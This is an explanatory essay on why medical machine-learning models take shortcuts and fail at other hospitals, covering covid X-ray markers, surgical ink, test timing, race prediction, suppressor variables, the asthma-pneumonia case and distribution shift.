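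Researchers trained networks in the style of the published models. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The researchers had expected data from one region to be safer, so they also trained networks on the Valencian images, where the positives came from a regional hospital system and the negatives from a single hospital in the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on the other dataset.

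The researchers also tested explanations other than shortcuts. To see whether large networks were especially prone to the problem, they tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on image features, but neither transferred better. "Covid-19" may also have meant different things in the two datasets, since scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained even when the researchers counted a Valencian patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19 on the X-ray.

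They also altered the images directly. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps affected the negative image as much, and none affected the positive one as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single examples, so we can't tell from them how much the markers contributed on average. Still, a sound model's output should hardly change when a marker is swapped, because the marker has no bearing on whether the patient has covid-19.

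DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that the networks could also detect real changes in the lungs, but concluded that these changes accounted for only a minority of the performance. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021). In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the type of network had a limited effect, whereas collecting better data had a sizable one. The team recommends that every hospital in a study supply patients both with and without the disease, so that an image's source no longer reveals the diagnosis.

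Later work supports the emphasis on data collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect one type of shortcut at a time. Sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts, such as different side markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

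Microscope slides also carry traces of the laboratory that produced them. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses, stain it with different protocols and scan it with different optics. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists these differences among the obstacles to transferring models between laboratories. One group in that review treated even the glass slide and the sample's position on it as sources of bias. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes networks that easily identified which institution had submitted a cancer slide, then used that information to predict the patient's outcome. A patient from a minority group may then receive a prognosis based on typical outcomes at her hospital rather than on her tumour.

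To show how easily a network can produce a medically absurd result, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays (thousands of them, according to NYU) to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy as moderate, at least for refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks relied on confounders such as X-ray equipment and the markers of particular clinical sites. Presumably eating habits differed between the sites.

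The same networks could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues had only marginal success in removing these biases, because the networks picked up other hidden patterns instead. This is more worrying than the result about beans, which they could recognise as nonsense because they had chosen a nonsensical question. If they had asked about a disease that might plausibly affect the knee, an equally accurate result could have been mistaken for a discovery.

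### Traces of treatment

Signs of treatment, such as the chest drain beside a collapsed lung, accompany the disease in almost any archive.

Ink is another such sign, because surgeons often outline a suspicious mole on the skin before removing it. In a collection of photographs, ink is therefore likely to be more common around melanomas than around benign moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a test that Winkler and colleagues published in 2019 of a network for telling melanomas from benign moles. The network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were skin markings next to them, and its specificity dropped significantly.

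The correlation depends entirely on when people use the pen, so it would vanish in a clinic that outlined every mole before photographing it. In practice, the error would also tend to reinforce doctors' suspicions: a doctor who is unsure about a mole outlines it, the outline raises the network's risk estimate, and the patient has an unnecessary operation.

Whether a marking does harm depends on what the model has to predict. The melanoma study that describes this test kept images with surgical markings in its data. Its network had to separate invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of skin. Every lesion needed surgery, so the markings could not indicate which were benign. The researchers accept that some risk remained, because doctors may be more likely to outline thicker and more suspicious-looking melanomas.

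Treatment can also make a risk factor look protective. For example, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients from dying because hospitals gave those with asthma more intensive care.

### Decisions by staff

Hospital records capture decisions to measure patients as well as the measurements themselves. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff on an ordinary ward take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds three to four hours later. When staff take blood at another time, it is often because the patient has alarming symptoms. The hour of the order can therefore predict death, in some cases more strongly than the test result, as Agniel and colleagues reported in 2018.

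Suppose a hospital patient has a blood test at three in the morning and the result is normal. The result alone would reassure a doctor, but a model that also uses the time of the order may predict a high risk. In that hospital the prediction may well be right, because someone was worried enough to wake the patient for the test.

But the association depends on the hospital's timetable. If another hospital collects its routine samples in the evening, or has a laboratory that works through the night and staff who send samples at any hour, a late test is not very informative there. The association can also break in the original hospital if managers move the morning round or software starts ordering tests automatically.

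A clinician's worry is often well founded, so an urgent test order can help predict a patient's risk. Whether this correlation is spurious may depend on how the model is used. The source of the information may not matter for some purposes, such as predicting how many beds a hospital will need. But a doctor who consults the model about a patient wants evidence beyond her own suspicion, and an estimate that is high mainly because she ordered an urgent test doesn't provide it.

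The same pattern can mislead researchers. The circadian review describes a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' blood glucose that other researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the cycle arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

The quantity of data matters as well as its timing. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists rate each patient's health before an operation, with class 1 for healthy people and class 4 for those whose illness is a constant threat to life. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A model could therefore estimate fairly well how sick someone is by counting entries, without using their values. A missing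 test result is also informative, since it often means that no one thought the test necessary.

Developers can make this worse by keeping only the patients with complete records, which looks like good practice. Doing so selects sicker patients, and the model may then perform badly when used on healthier ones.

Laboratory testing in clinical practice "is never a random process", as Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues (2010) write in *Testing bias in clinical databases*. Most databases contain only the results that someone requested, so it is hard to separate the value of a result from the decision to request it. Utrecht's university hospital is an exception, because when its laboratory runs certain blood tests, it also measures neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, whether or not the doctor asked for them. The study used these unrequested counts as a comparison group for the requested ones.

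### Patient attributes that a network can read from an image

Many diseases are more common in one sex, age group or racial group than in another. A network that can detect the group from an image can use the group's average risk in place of signs of disease, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital's average risk.

Radiologists have generally believed that a patient's race is almost impossible to see on an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance remained high on images from other institutions.

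The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body build was a weak predictor, with body-mass index alone reaching an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached just 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, but networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95 after bone density information was removed from the X-rays. Local equipment did not explain the result either, since networks trained on images from a single machine or a single location could also predict race.

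Information about race was spread across the X-ray. In most cases, the networks could predict race from a ninth of the image nearly as well as from the whole. They did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, and could still predict race after filtering left no anatomy a person could recognise. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cause, and warn that the information will be difficult to remove when developers don't want a network to use it.

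Two other results limit how far this generalises. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, using 1,296 chest X-rays, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the difference, though they could not obtain those images to check. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The experiments suggest that the networks guessed race by predicting known confounders that differ between racial groups in large populations. This explanation fits the ultrasound results better than the X-ray results of Gichoya and colleagues, whose networks stayed accurate at other institutions and who found that the obvious proxies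 predicted race poorly.

None of this proves that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race, because a network that can extract a feature when trained to do so may not use it in another task. However, Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray models given only the image wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones. Recognition of race is one possible mechanism.

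A diagnostic model that relied on race could fail elsewhere for two reasons. The racial mix of patients varies, and the share of Black patients in Gichoya and colleagues' datasets ranged from 6% to 72%. The relation between race and recorded disease also varies, because it depends on living conditions and on who gets to see a doctor, both of which differ between cities.

Attributes can also be shortcuts that an external test misses. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest, and the networks still did both well at other hospitals. If more men than women had covid-19 at both the original hospital and the new one, a model could gain some accuracy at each from sex alone, which is already on the patient's chart.

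### Biological markers that occur together

The last source is real biological correlation, which is the hardest to call an error. Many cancer drugs work only if the tumour has a certain biomarker, such as a mutation in a given gene. Laboratories find biomarkers with molecular tests, which take time and money, so developers hope to predict them from the microscope slides that pathologists already prepare. But biomarkers tend to occur together. In bowel cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of DNA errors that builds up when a cell's repair system fails.

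MSI can be visible in tumour tissue. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* reports that cancers of the womb lining with MSI often contain many lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. A network trained to find BRAF mutations may therefore learn to find MSI instead.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bowel tumours, 150 have MSI. BRAF is mutated in 60 of those 150 and in 60 of the other 850. A network that detects MSI perfectly but can't detect BRAF mutations directly would flag 60 of the 120 mutated tumours and 90 of the 880 others, giving it an AUC of 0.70 for BRAF. Within either MSI group, its AUC would be only 0.50, because it gives every tumour in the group the same result. At a hospital where only 12 of the 120 mutated tumours had MSI, the network would miss the other 108.

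Dawood, Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick looked for this pattern in more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. They published the study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, and the university summarised the results in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026). The researchers compared leading deep-learning methods. According to The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts*, they also checked how the methods' accuracy at detecting one biomarker depended on the status of others, including pairs that rarely occur together. In such pairs, the presence of one marker suggests that the other is absent, which is as good a clue as two markers usually occurring together.

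Accuracy fell substantially when the team scored the models only on tumours with MSI, or only on high-grade breast cancers. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look under a microscope, and it is also correlated with many biomarkers. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while a prediction from grade alone was about 75% accurate. The models may have detected something beyond grade in these tasks, but most of their accuracy could be achieved using the grade the pathologist had already assigned.

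The womb cancer review found a related problem in models that predict tumour mutation burden, the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA, which can help doctors decide on immunotherapy. Tumour subtype, cell type and grade all confound these predictions, and researchers have repeatedly tested the models on the same public patient dataset. The mix of subtypes and grades in that dataset is fixed, so every test contains the same correlations.

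Unlike a scanner mark, a biological association may hold at many hospitals, since tumours with MSI will still have BRAF mutations more often than others. It stops holding when the mix of tumours changes, and relying on it gives some patients wrong results even where it holds on average. A woman whose tumour has a BRAF mutation but no MSI would get a negative result from the imaginary network at every hospital, and could miss a drug that targets the mutation. The Warwick team therefore advises against replacing molecular tests with the current models, but says the models could be useful in research and in deciding which patients to test first.

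## Why can a simple model still be inscrutable?

The heart attack model from the first section has ten weights and a constant, so a doctor with a calculator could work out any patient's risk by hand. She could also change the blood pressure value and see how much the risk changes. But she wouldn't learn from the formula why blood pressure has the weight it has, or whether that weight would still be right at a hospital that treats low blood pressure differently. She needs to know both to judge whether the model will work at other hospitals.

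Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people mean several different things when they call a model interpretable. Some mean simulatability, where a person could take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Others mean decomposability, where every input and every weight has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might collect all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. We can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best solution, for instance, but we have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. People also use the word for post-hoc explanations, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of similar patients, which may be useful without describing how the model works.

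Lipton concludes that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. Nobody can step through a regression with thousands of inputs, and a linear model often matches a network's performance only after developers have combined the raw measurements into complicated features with no plain meaning. The heart attack model avoids both problems because it is short and uses inputs like age and blood pressure. But a model can be transparent in all of Lipton's senses and still fail to transfer to new settings or reveal causes, which he lists separately as goals people hope to reach by interpreting a model.

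### A useful feature that has nothing to do with the disease

A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with only two features. Let y be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for patients without it, with equal numbers of each. The features are

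x₁ = y + e₁

x₂ = e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed noise, unrelated to y, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Because x₂ contains only noise, anyone who guesses the diagnosis from x₂ alone will be right half the time. But e₂ tends to be high when e₁ is high, so x₂ gives a rough idea of how far the noise has pushed x₁ up or down. The best estimate of e₁ from x₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best linear model subtracts it from x₁. It predicts disease when

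w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0, where w₂ = −(c·s₁/s₂)w₁

Haufe and colleagues plot their example with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation c is 0.8, then c·s₁/s₂ is 1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so the weight for x₂ is slightly larger in magnitude even though x₂ has nothing to do with the disease.

Suppose a patient has the disease but the noise in her first measurement is −1.5, so x₁ is −0.5. A model that used only x₁ would classify her as healthy. If her x₂ is −1.2, the two-feature model computes 0.70 × (−0.5) − 0.71 × (−1.2) = 0.50, which is above zero, so it classifies her correctly. Across all patients, the subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 and raises accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%.

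Suppose a second hospital has the same amount of noise in each feature, but the two noises are unrelated, perhaps because the measurements come from separate machines. Subtracting x₂ then adds noise, and the variance rises to 1.31.

| Hospital | Accuracy with x₁ only | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|
| First, noise correlation 0.8 | 86.8% | 96.9% |
| Second, noise correlation 0 | 86.8% | 80.9% |

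Testing the model on held-out patients from the first hospital would confirm the 96.9%. Comparing the two hospitals one feature at a time would also reveal no problem, because x₁ and x₂ each have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, among the sick and among the healthy. Strictly speaking, x₂ isn't a shortcut, because it has no association with the outcome at either hospital.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with age and blood pressure. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by comparing each patient's pressure with what is usual at her age. If pressure rises with age and the disease goes with high pressure, a linear model does this by giving age a negative weight. A doctor who reads the formula may conclude that old age protects against the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI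 using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. The model needs the patient's sex to interpret the marker correctly, and a clinician may take this to mean that sex affects the disease.

Some datasets store blood pressure as a difference from the normal value for the patient's age. A model that had learned to correct blood pressure for age would correct it a second time at a hospital that stores it this way, so the correction would stop working.

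A developer who is unsure about a weight may use a feature attribution method, which scores each input by its importance. Many of these methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how popular methods would score x₁ and x₂. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In a linear model this is just the weight, so x₂ gets −0.71. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much worse the model does. Shuffling x₂ breaks its link with the noise in x₁, as the move to the second hospital did, so accuracy falls from 96.9% to 80.9% and x₂ appears important.

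Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that give suppressors importance also includes:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient
- SHAP and the Shapley values behind it, which divide a prediction among the features (for Shapley values, the result may depend on how the developer sets up the calculation)
- partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies
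- counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to the inputs that would change the prediction
- integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, all common for neural networks
- pixel flipping, which removes parts of an image to see whether the prediction gets worse, and which researchers also use to check other methods

The problem also occurs in non-linear models. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) built a non-linear example with two informative features and a suppressor, and LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all gave the suppressor substantial importance. They suggest that, in practice, a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain might also use a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. The explanation would then highlight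 both regions.

These scores are correct in a narrow sense, because the model's accuracy does depend on x₂. They mislead when a reader takes a high score as evidence that the feature is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that most users of the scores assume this, whether they are checking a model against medical knowledge or looking for something to treat. An alternative method, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output and gives x₂ exactly zero. The zero correctly shows that x₂ is unrelated to the disease, but a developer who saw only that score would not know that the model depends on x₂ and will fail when the noise changes.

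### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets.

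Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor faster. The project's logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight too.

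The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its 46 features come from the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray, and none records the treatment the patient later received. The weight on asthma therefore combined the effect of the disease with the effect of the care that usually followed. Anyone could read the weight, but its cause was not in the model. The researchers learned the likely explanation from doctors, who knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

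Suppose 6% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, but 20% would die if treated at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict a 6% risk, and its predictions would hold up on held-out patients. If the hospital then used the model to decide whom to admit, it would send these patients home because their predicted risk is well below the average of 11%, and 20% of them would die. Lipton describes this as a failure of transfer, since using the model changes the treatment that made its predictions accurate.

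Whether the weight is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurance company estimating how many patients will survive would want the lower risk estimate, because its customers will receive the intensive care.

Removing asthma from the pneumonia data would not solve the problem. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, explain that a learning algorithm extracts as much signal as it can from the features it has, and so indirectly models the ones it lacks. The data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease. If developers deleted asthma and retrained the model, those two features would probably take over some of asthma's negative weight, and the mistake would be harder to spot.

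### Weights that depend on the other inputs

A weight in a regression describes what a feature adds once all the other inputs are in the formula. Adding or removing other inputs can change the weight, even from positive to negative. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

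Here is how that could happen with 2,000 imaginary people. The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups, but older people are at higher risk and more likely to get vaccinated.

| | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Not vaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

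A logistic regression that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of about +0.17. Adding age group as an input changes that weight to about −0.8. Neither model is wrong. Vaccinated people in this population are slightly more likely to catch flu overall. But a doctor who read the first model as advice would tell patients to avoid the vaccine.

The same thing happens in real hospital data. *Accounting for clustering in automated variable selection using hospital data* used the lasso to predict how long patients with chronic lung disease would stay in hospital. Whether an admission was planned ranked among the five most important predictors in all 20 subsamples when the model didn't include which hospital each patient was in, and in none when it did. Data on heart attack patients gave the same result. The likely reason is that some hospitals have both more planned admissions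 and different lengths of stay, so planned admission was partly a stand-in for the hospital. Someone reading the model without hospitals would have had no reason to suspect this, because planned admission is a sensible predictor of length of stay.

Weights can also change when the list of inputs stays the same. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* fitted the same kind of logistic regression separately at four hospitals. A longer stay was associated with a lower risk of readmission at one hospital and a higher risk at two others, and all three associations were statistically significant. An anxiety diagnosis was also associated with a higher risk at one hospital and a lower risk at another, and no predictor was significant at all four. Each of the four models is easy to read, but we can't tell from them what weight to expect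 at a fifth hospital.

### Different models that are equally accurate

Often, many models built from the same dataset and inputs predict about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and they call the group of near-equal models the Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation back to at least 1989. The effect is related to the instability of rebuilt models, but it can occur even when the patients stay the same, because the developer can choose a different, equally reasonable model.

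If two blood tests of kidney function, creatinine and urea, rise and fall together at the training hospital and are put on the same scale, a formula can use twice the creatinine, twice the urea, or their sum and give nearly the same risk for every patient. A small detail of the software could determine which formula is chosen. The choice matters at a hospital that seldom measures urea and records a normal value when it hasn't. There, the urea formula would miss most patients with failing kidneys, the creatinine formula would work as before, and the sum would perform somewhere in between. The developers could not have learned which formula to prefer by testing them at the training hospital.

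Real models trained on the same patients can rank different features as most important. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* compared models that predict blood clots in hospital patients. A central line, which is a tube placed in a large vein, was the most important predictor in both a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. It was not in the random forest's top ten, which included oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride level. Some of this difference may arise only because the random forest measured importance in another way. But a doctor who asked what puts her patients at risk of a clot would get a different answer depending on which model the hospital used. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models in a Rashomon set often give features conflicting importance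 scores.

Equally good models can also disagree about individual patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, argues that choosing one such model as the best is effectively arbitrary, and so are the predictions for any patient on whom the models differ. The models were more consistent about patients they tended to get right. Larger models could be both more accurate and more consistent, so choosing a simple model does not protect against this disagreement. The study proposes passing disputed cases to a doctor, which removed the measurable disagreement, but it did not examine the effect on doctors' decisions or on patients.

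Agreement between models is weak evidence that they will work at other hospitals. If a dozen different models were all trained on data from the hospital with the portable scanner, they might all base their predictions on whether that scanner was used, and so agree about nearly every patient.

### Can experts repair what they can read?

The computer scientists Rich Caruana and Cynthia Rudin defend transparent models. Wilming, Budding and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rudin for the view that shallow decision trees, and linear models with few enough features, are inherently interpretable. Defenders of transparent models see the asthma case as a success, because a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern before any patient was harmed.

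The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the dataset with 14,199 patients it was ahead by about 0.02. The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still decided against using a network because they couldn't find out what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. In the logistic regression, they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

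Giving up the networks had a cost in accuracy, which Caruana and colleagues later tried to avoid with a more flexible transparent model. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can be flat up to age 50 and then climb, and it adds up the values from all the curves. Their version also includes heat maps for a few pairs of features. On the pneumonia data it had 56 terms and the highest AUC of the five methods they compared:

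| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but they show that a hospital would have lost no accuracy by choosing the readable model here. If a dataset allows many equally accurate models, it makes sense to look among them for one that doctors can check.

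The curves revealed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate looked strange, and the researchers found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had entered zero when they didn't measure the pulse or assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a normal pulse as 75, the model would have no data for that value. This problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a large neural network.

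Weld and Bansal argue that a missing feature, such as treatment, can distort any model, but the odd result is immediately apparent only in a readable one. The developers can then correct the curve by hand, or add a feature, such as whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain.

Doctors have begun to make such corrections. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for redrawing the curves of an additive model on screen. One physician used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.865, but its temperature curve had a peak in risk at 96°F with no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F. Doctors may have caused the dip by delaying treatment while they waited to see whether a drug would bring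 the fever down. The physician removed both, worried that a very sick child whose temperature fell in a dip might not trigger an alarm. Wang and colleagues expected a large hospital to adapt the edited model for its own use.

This is good evidence that experts can find and change patterns that look wrong to them, but it doesn't show how many wrong patterns they miss. The asthma weight stood out because it contradicted what every doctor believes. A spurious weight that points in the expected direction would not stand out. The portable-scanner rule from the first section is transparent, with only one input, but many doctors would find it reasonable that patients too frail to leave their beds have more pneumonia. The chest pain pattern went unrecognised for about twenty years, even though the original project had readable models. According to Caruana, this was because the rule-based model had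 learned no rule about it.

A simple model can also be too large to check. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model that predicts readmission to hospital, and it was about as accurate as boosted trees (an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. To show that it was readable, they went through the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. That may well help a doctor with those patients, but it leaves the other terms unchecked, and any of them could contain a misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

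Experts who notice something odd in a model may not agree on what it means, because the same curve can fit more than one explanation. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death drops after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, since very few patients were over 95. Weld and Bansal suggest that patients who reach 100 may receive more aggressive care. If the drop is overfitting, someone editing the model should flatten the curve. If it comes from more aggressive care, the case resembles asthma, and the true risk without that care could be higher than the curve shows at any age.

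Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their models rest on correlation, though it is tempting to read them causally, and that the curves would change if they added or removed features. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few features leaves fewer things to investigate. Both sides therefore agree that reading a weight doesn't explain what produced it, and they disagree mainly about how useful it is to read it anyway. Neither side has measured that usefulness directly. The case for transparent models rests on a handful of errors that experts caught, with no count of those they overlooked. The case against rests on proofs and constructed data, which show that suppressors can mislead a reader but not how often they mislead doctors in practice.

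Repairing the model also requires information from outside it. Setting the asthma weight to zero treats asthma as harmless, but doctors believe it raises the risk. To choose a positive weight, they would need to know how many asthma patients die without intensive care, and the records can't provide a reliable figure because these patients usually received that care.

The two-feature example shows how an edit can go wrong. Suppose a doctor sees the weight of −0.71 on x₂, knows that x₂ has nothing to do with the disease, and sets the weight to zero. At the first hospital, where the two features share their noise, accuracy falls from 96.9% to 86.8%. At the second, where the noises are unrelated, the same edit raises it from 80.9% to 86.8%. The formula is identical in both places, so to know whether the edit will help, she would have to ask the people who take the measurements whether the features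 still share their noise.

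## What goes wrong when a model is moved to another hospital?

Real hospitals differ in many more ways than the two-feature example shows. Some of these distribution shifts make a model worse at ranking patients by risk, which lowers its AUC. Others leave the ranking intact but make the predicted risks too high or too low, which developers can often correct with a single calculation.

| What differs at the new hospital | Ranking (AUC) | Calibration | Correction |
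|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Unchanged | Wrong | Adjust every risk with one formula |
| Mix of patients only | Can rise or fall | Unchanged, if the model was right for every kind of patient | None needed |
| Measurement and coding | Depends on the error | Usually wrong | Convert the values, if anyone knows the error |
| Relation between features and outcome | Often worse | Usually wrong | Refit the model on local patients |

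### Why ranking and calibration can fail separately

AUC compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't, so it depends on the distribution of features within each group but not on the size of the groups. Calibration depends on how often patients with given features have the condition. Van Amsterdam (2024) uses this difference in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* to work out which shifts worsen which measure.

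In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the features. Pneumonia raises a patient's temperature, and may well raise it as much in a small clinic as in a large hospital, even if far fewer of the clinic's patients have pneumonia. In van Amsterdam's simulation, the model uses one measurement, which averages 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUC is 0.76 at any prevalence, but a patient's risk changes with prevalence. A patient with a measurement of 0.5, midway between the two averages, has a 20% risk where the prevalence is 20% and a 50% risk where it is 50%. A model trained where the prevalence is 20% would predict a 20% risk for this patient in both places.

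Prognosis often works the other way round, because features such as age and cholesterol contribute to the outcome. A specialist clinic may see older and sicker people than a general practice does, while a person with a given age and cholesterol level has the same risk in either place. Calibration then holds, but the AUC can change a great deal. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of either 5% or 40%:

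| | Patients at 5% risk (events) | Patients at 40% risk (events) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 800 (40) | 200 (80) | 0.77 |
| Specialist clinic | 100 (5) | 900 (360) | 0.57 |

The model's AUC in the clinic is only 0.57, even though every risk it predicts there is correct. Nearly all the clinic's patients belong to the same risk group, so the model has little basis for ranking them. Its AUC would rise if it were moved from the clinic to a hospital whose patients varied more in risk.

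Van Amsterdam proves that a model stays perfectly calibrated when only the mix of patients changes, provided that it was right for every kind of patient to begin with. Real models rarely meet this condition. A model that is accurate for 60-year-olds but not for 90-year-olds will look well calibrated until it is moved to a hospital with many 90-year-olds.

Hospitals' laboratories can also differ in how they measure and report results. If the new laboratory's machine reads every value too high by the same small amount, the sum z in a logistic regression shifts equally for every patient. The ranking of patients stays the same, and developers can subtract the error. A change of units does more damage. American laboratories usually report creatinine, the blood test of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while most European ones use micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88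 times larger. A model that received the wrong unit would rank patients almost entirely by creatinine until somebody noticed and converted the values.

Other errors vary from patient to patient, and no conversion can correct them afterwards. One hospital may test everyone while another tests only patients who look ill, or a doctor may mention a patient's diabetes in a letter but never enter the code for it. Many models for sepsis in intensive care are built using the same few public databases. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of these models, warns that such models may reflect the databases' coding practices, measurement frequency and patterns of missing data.

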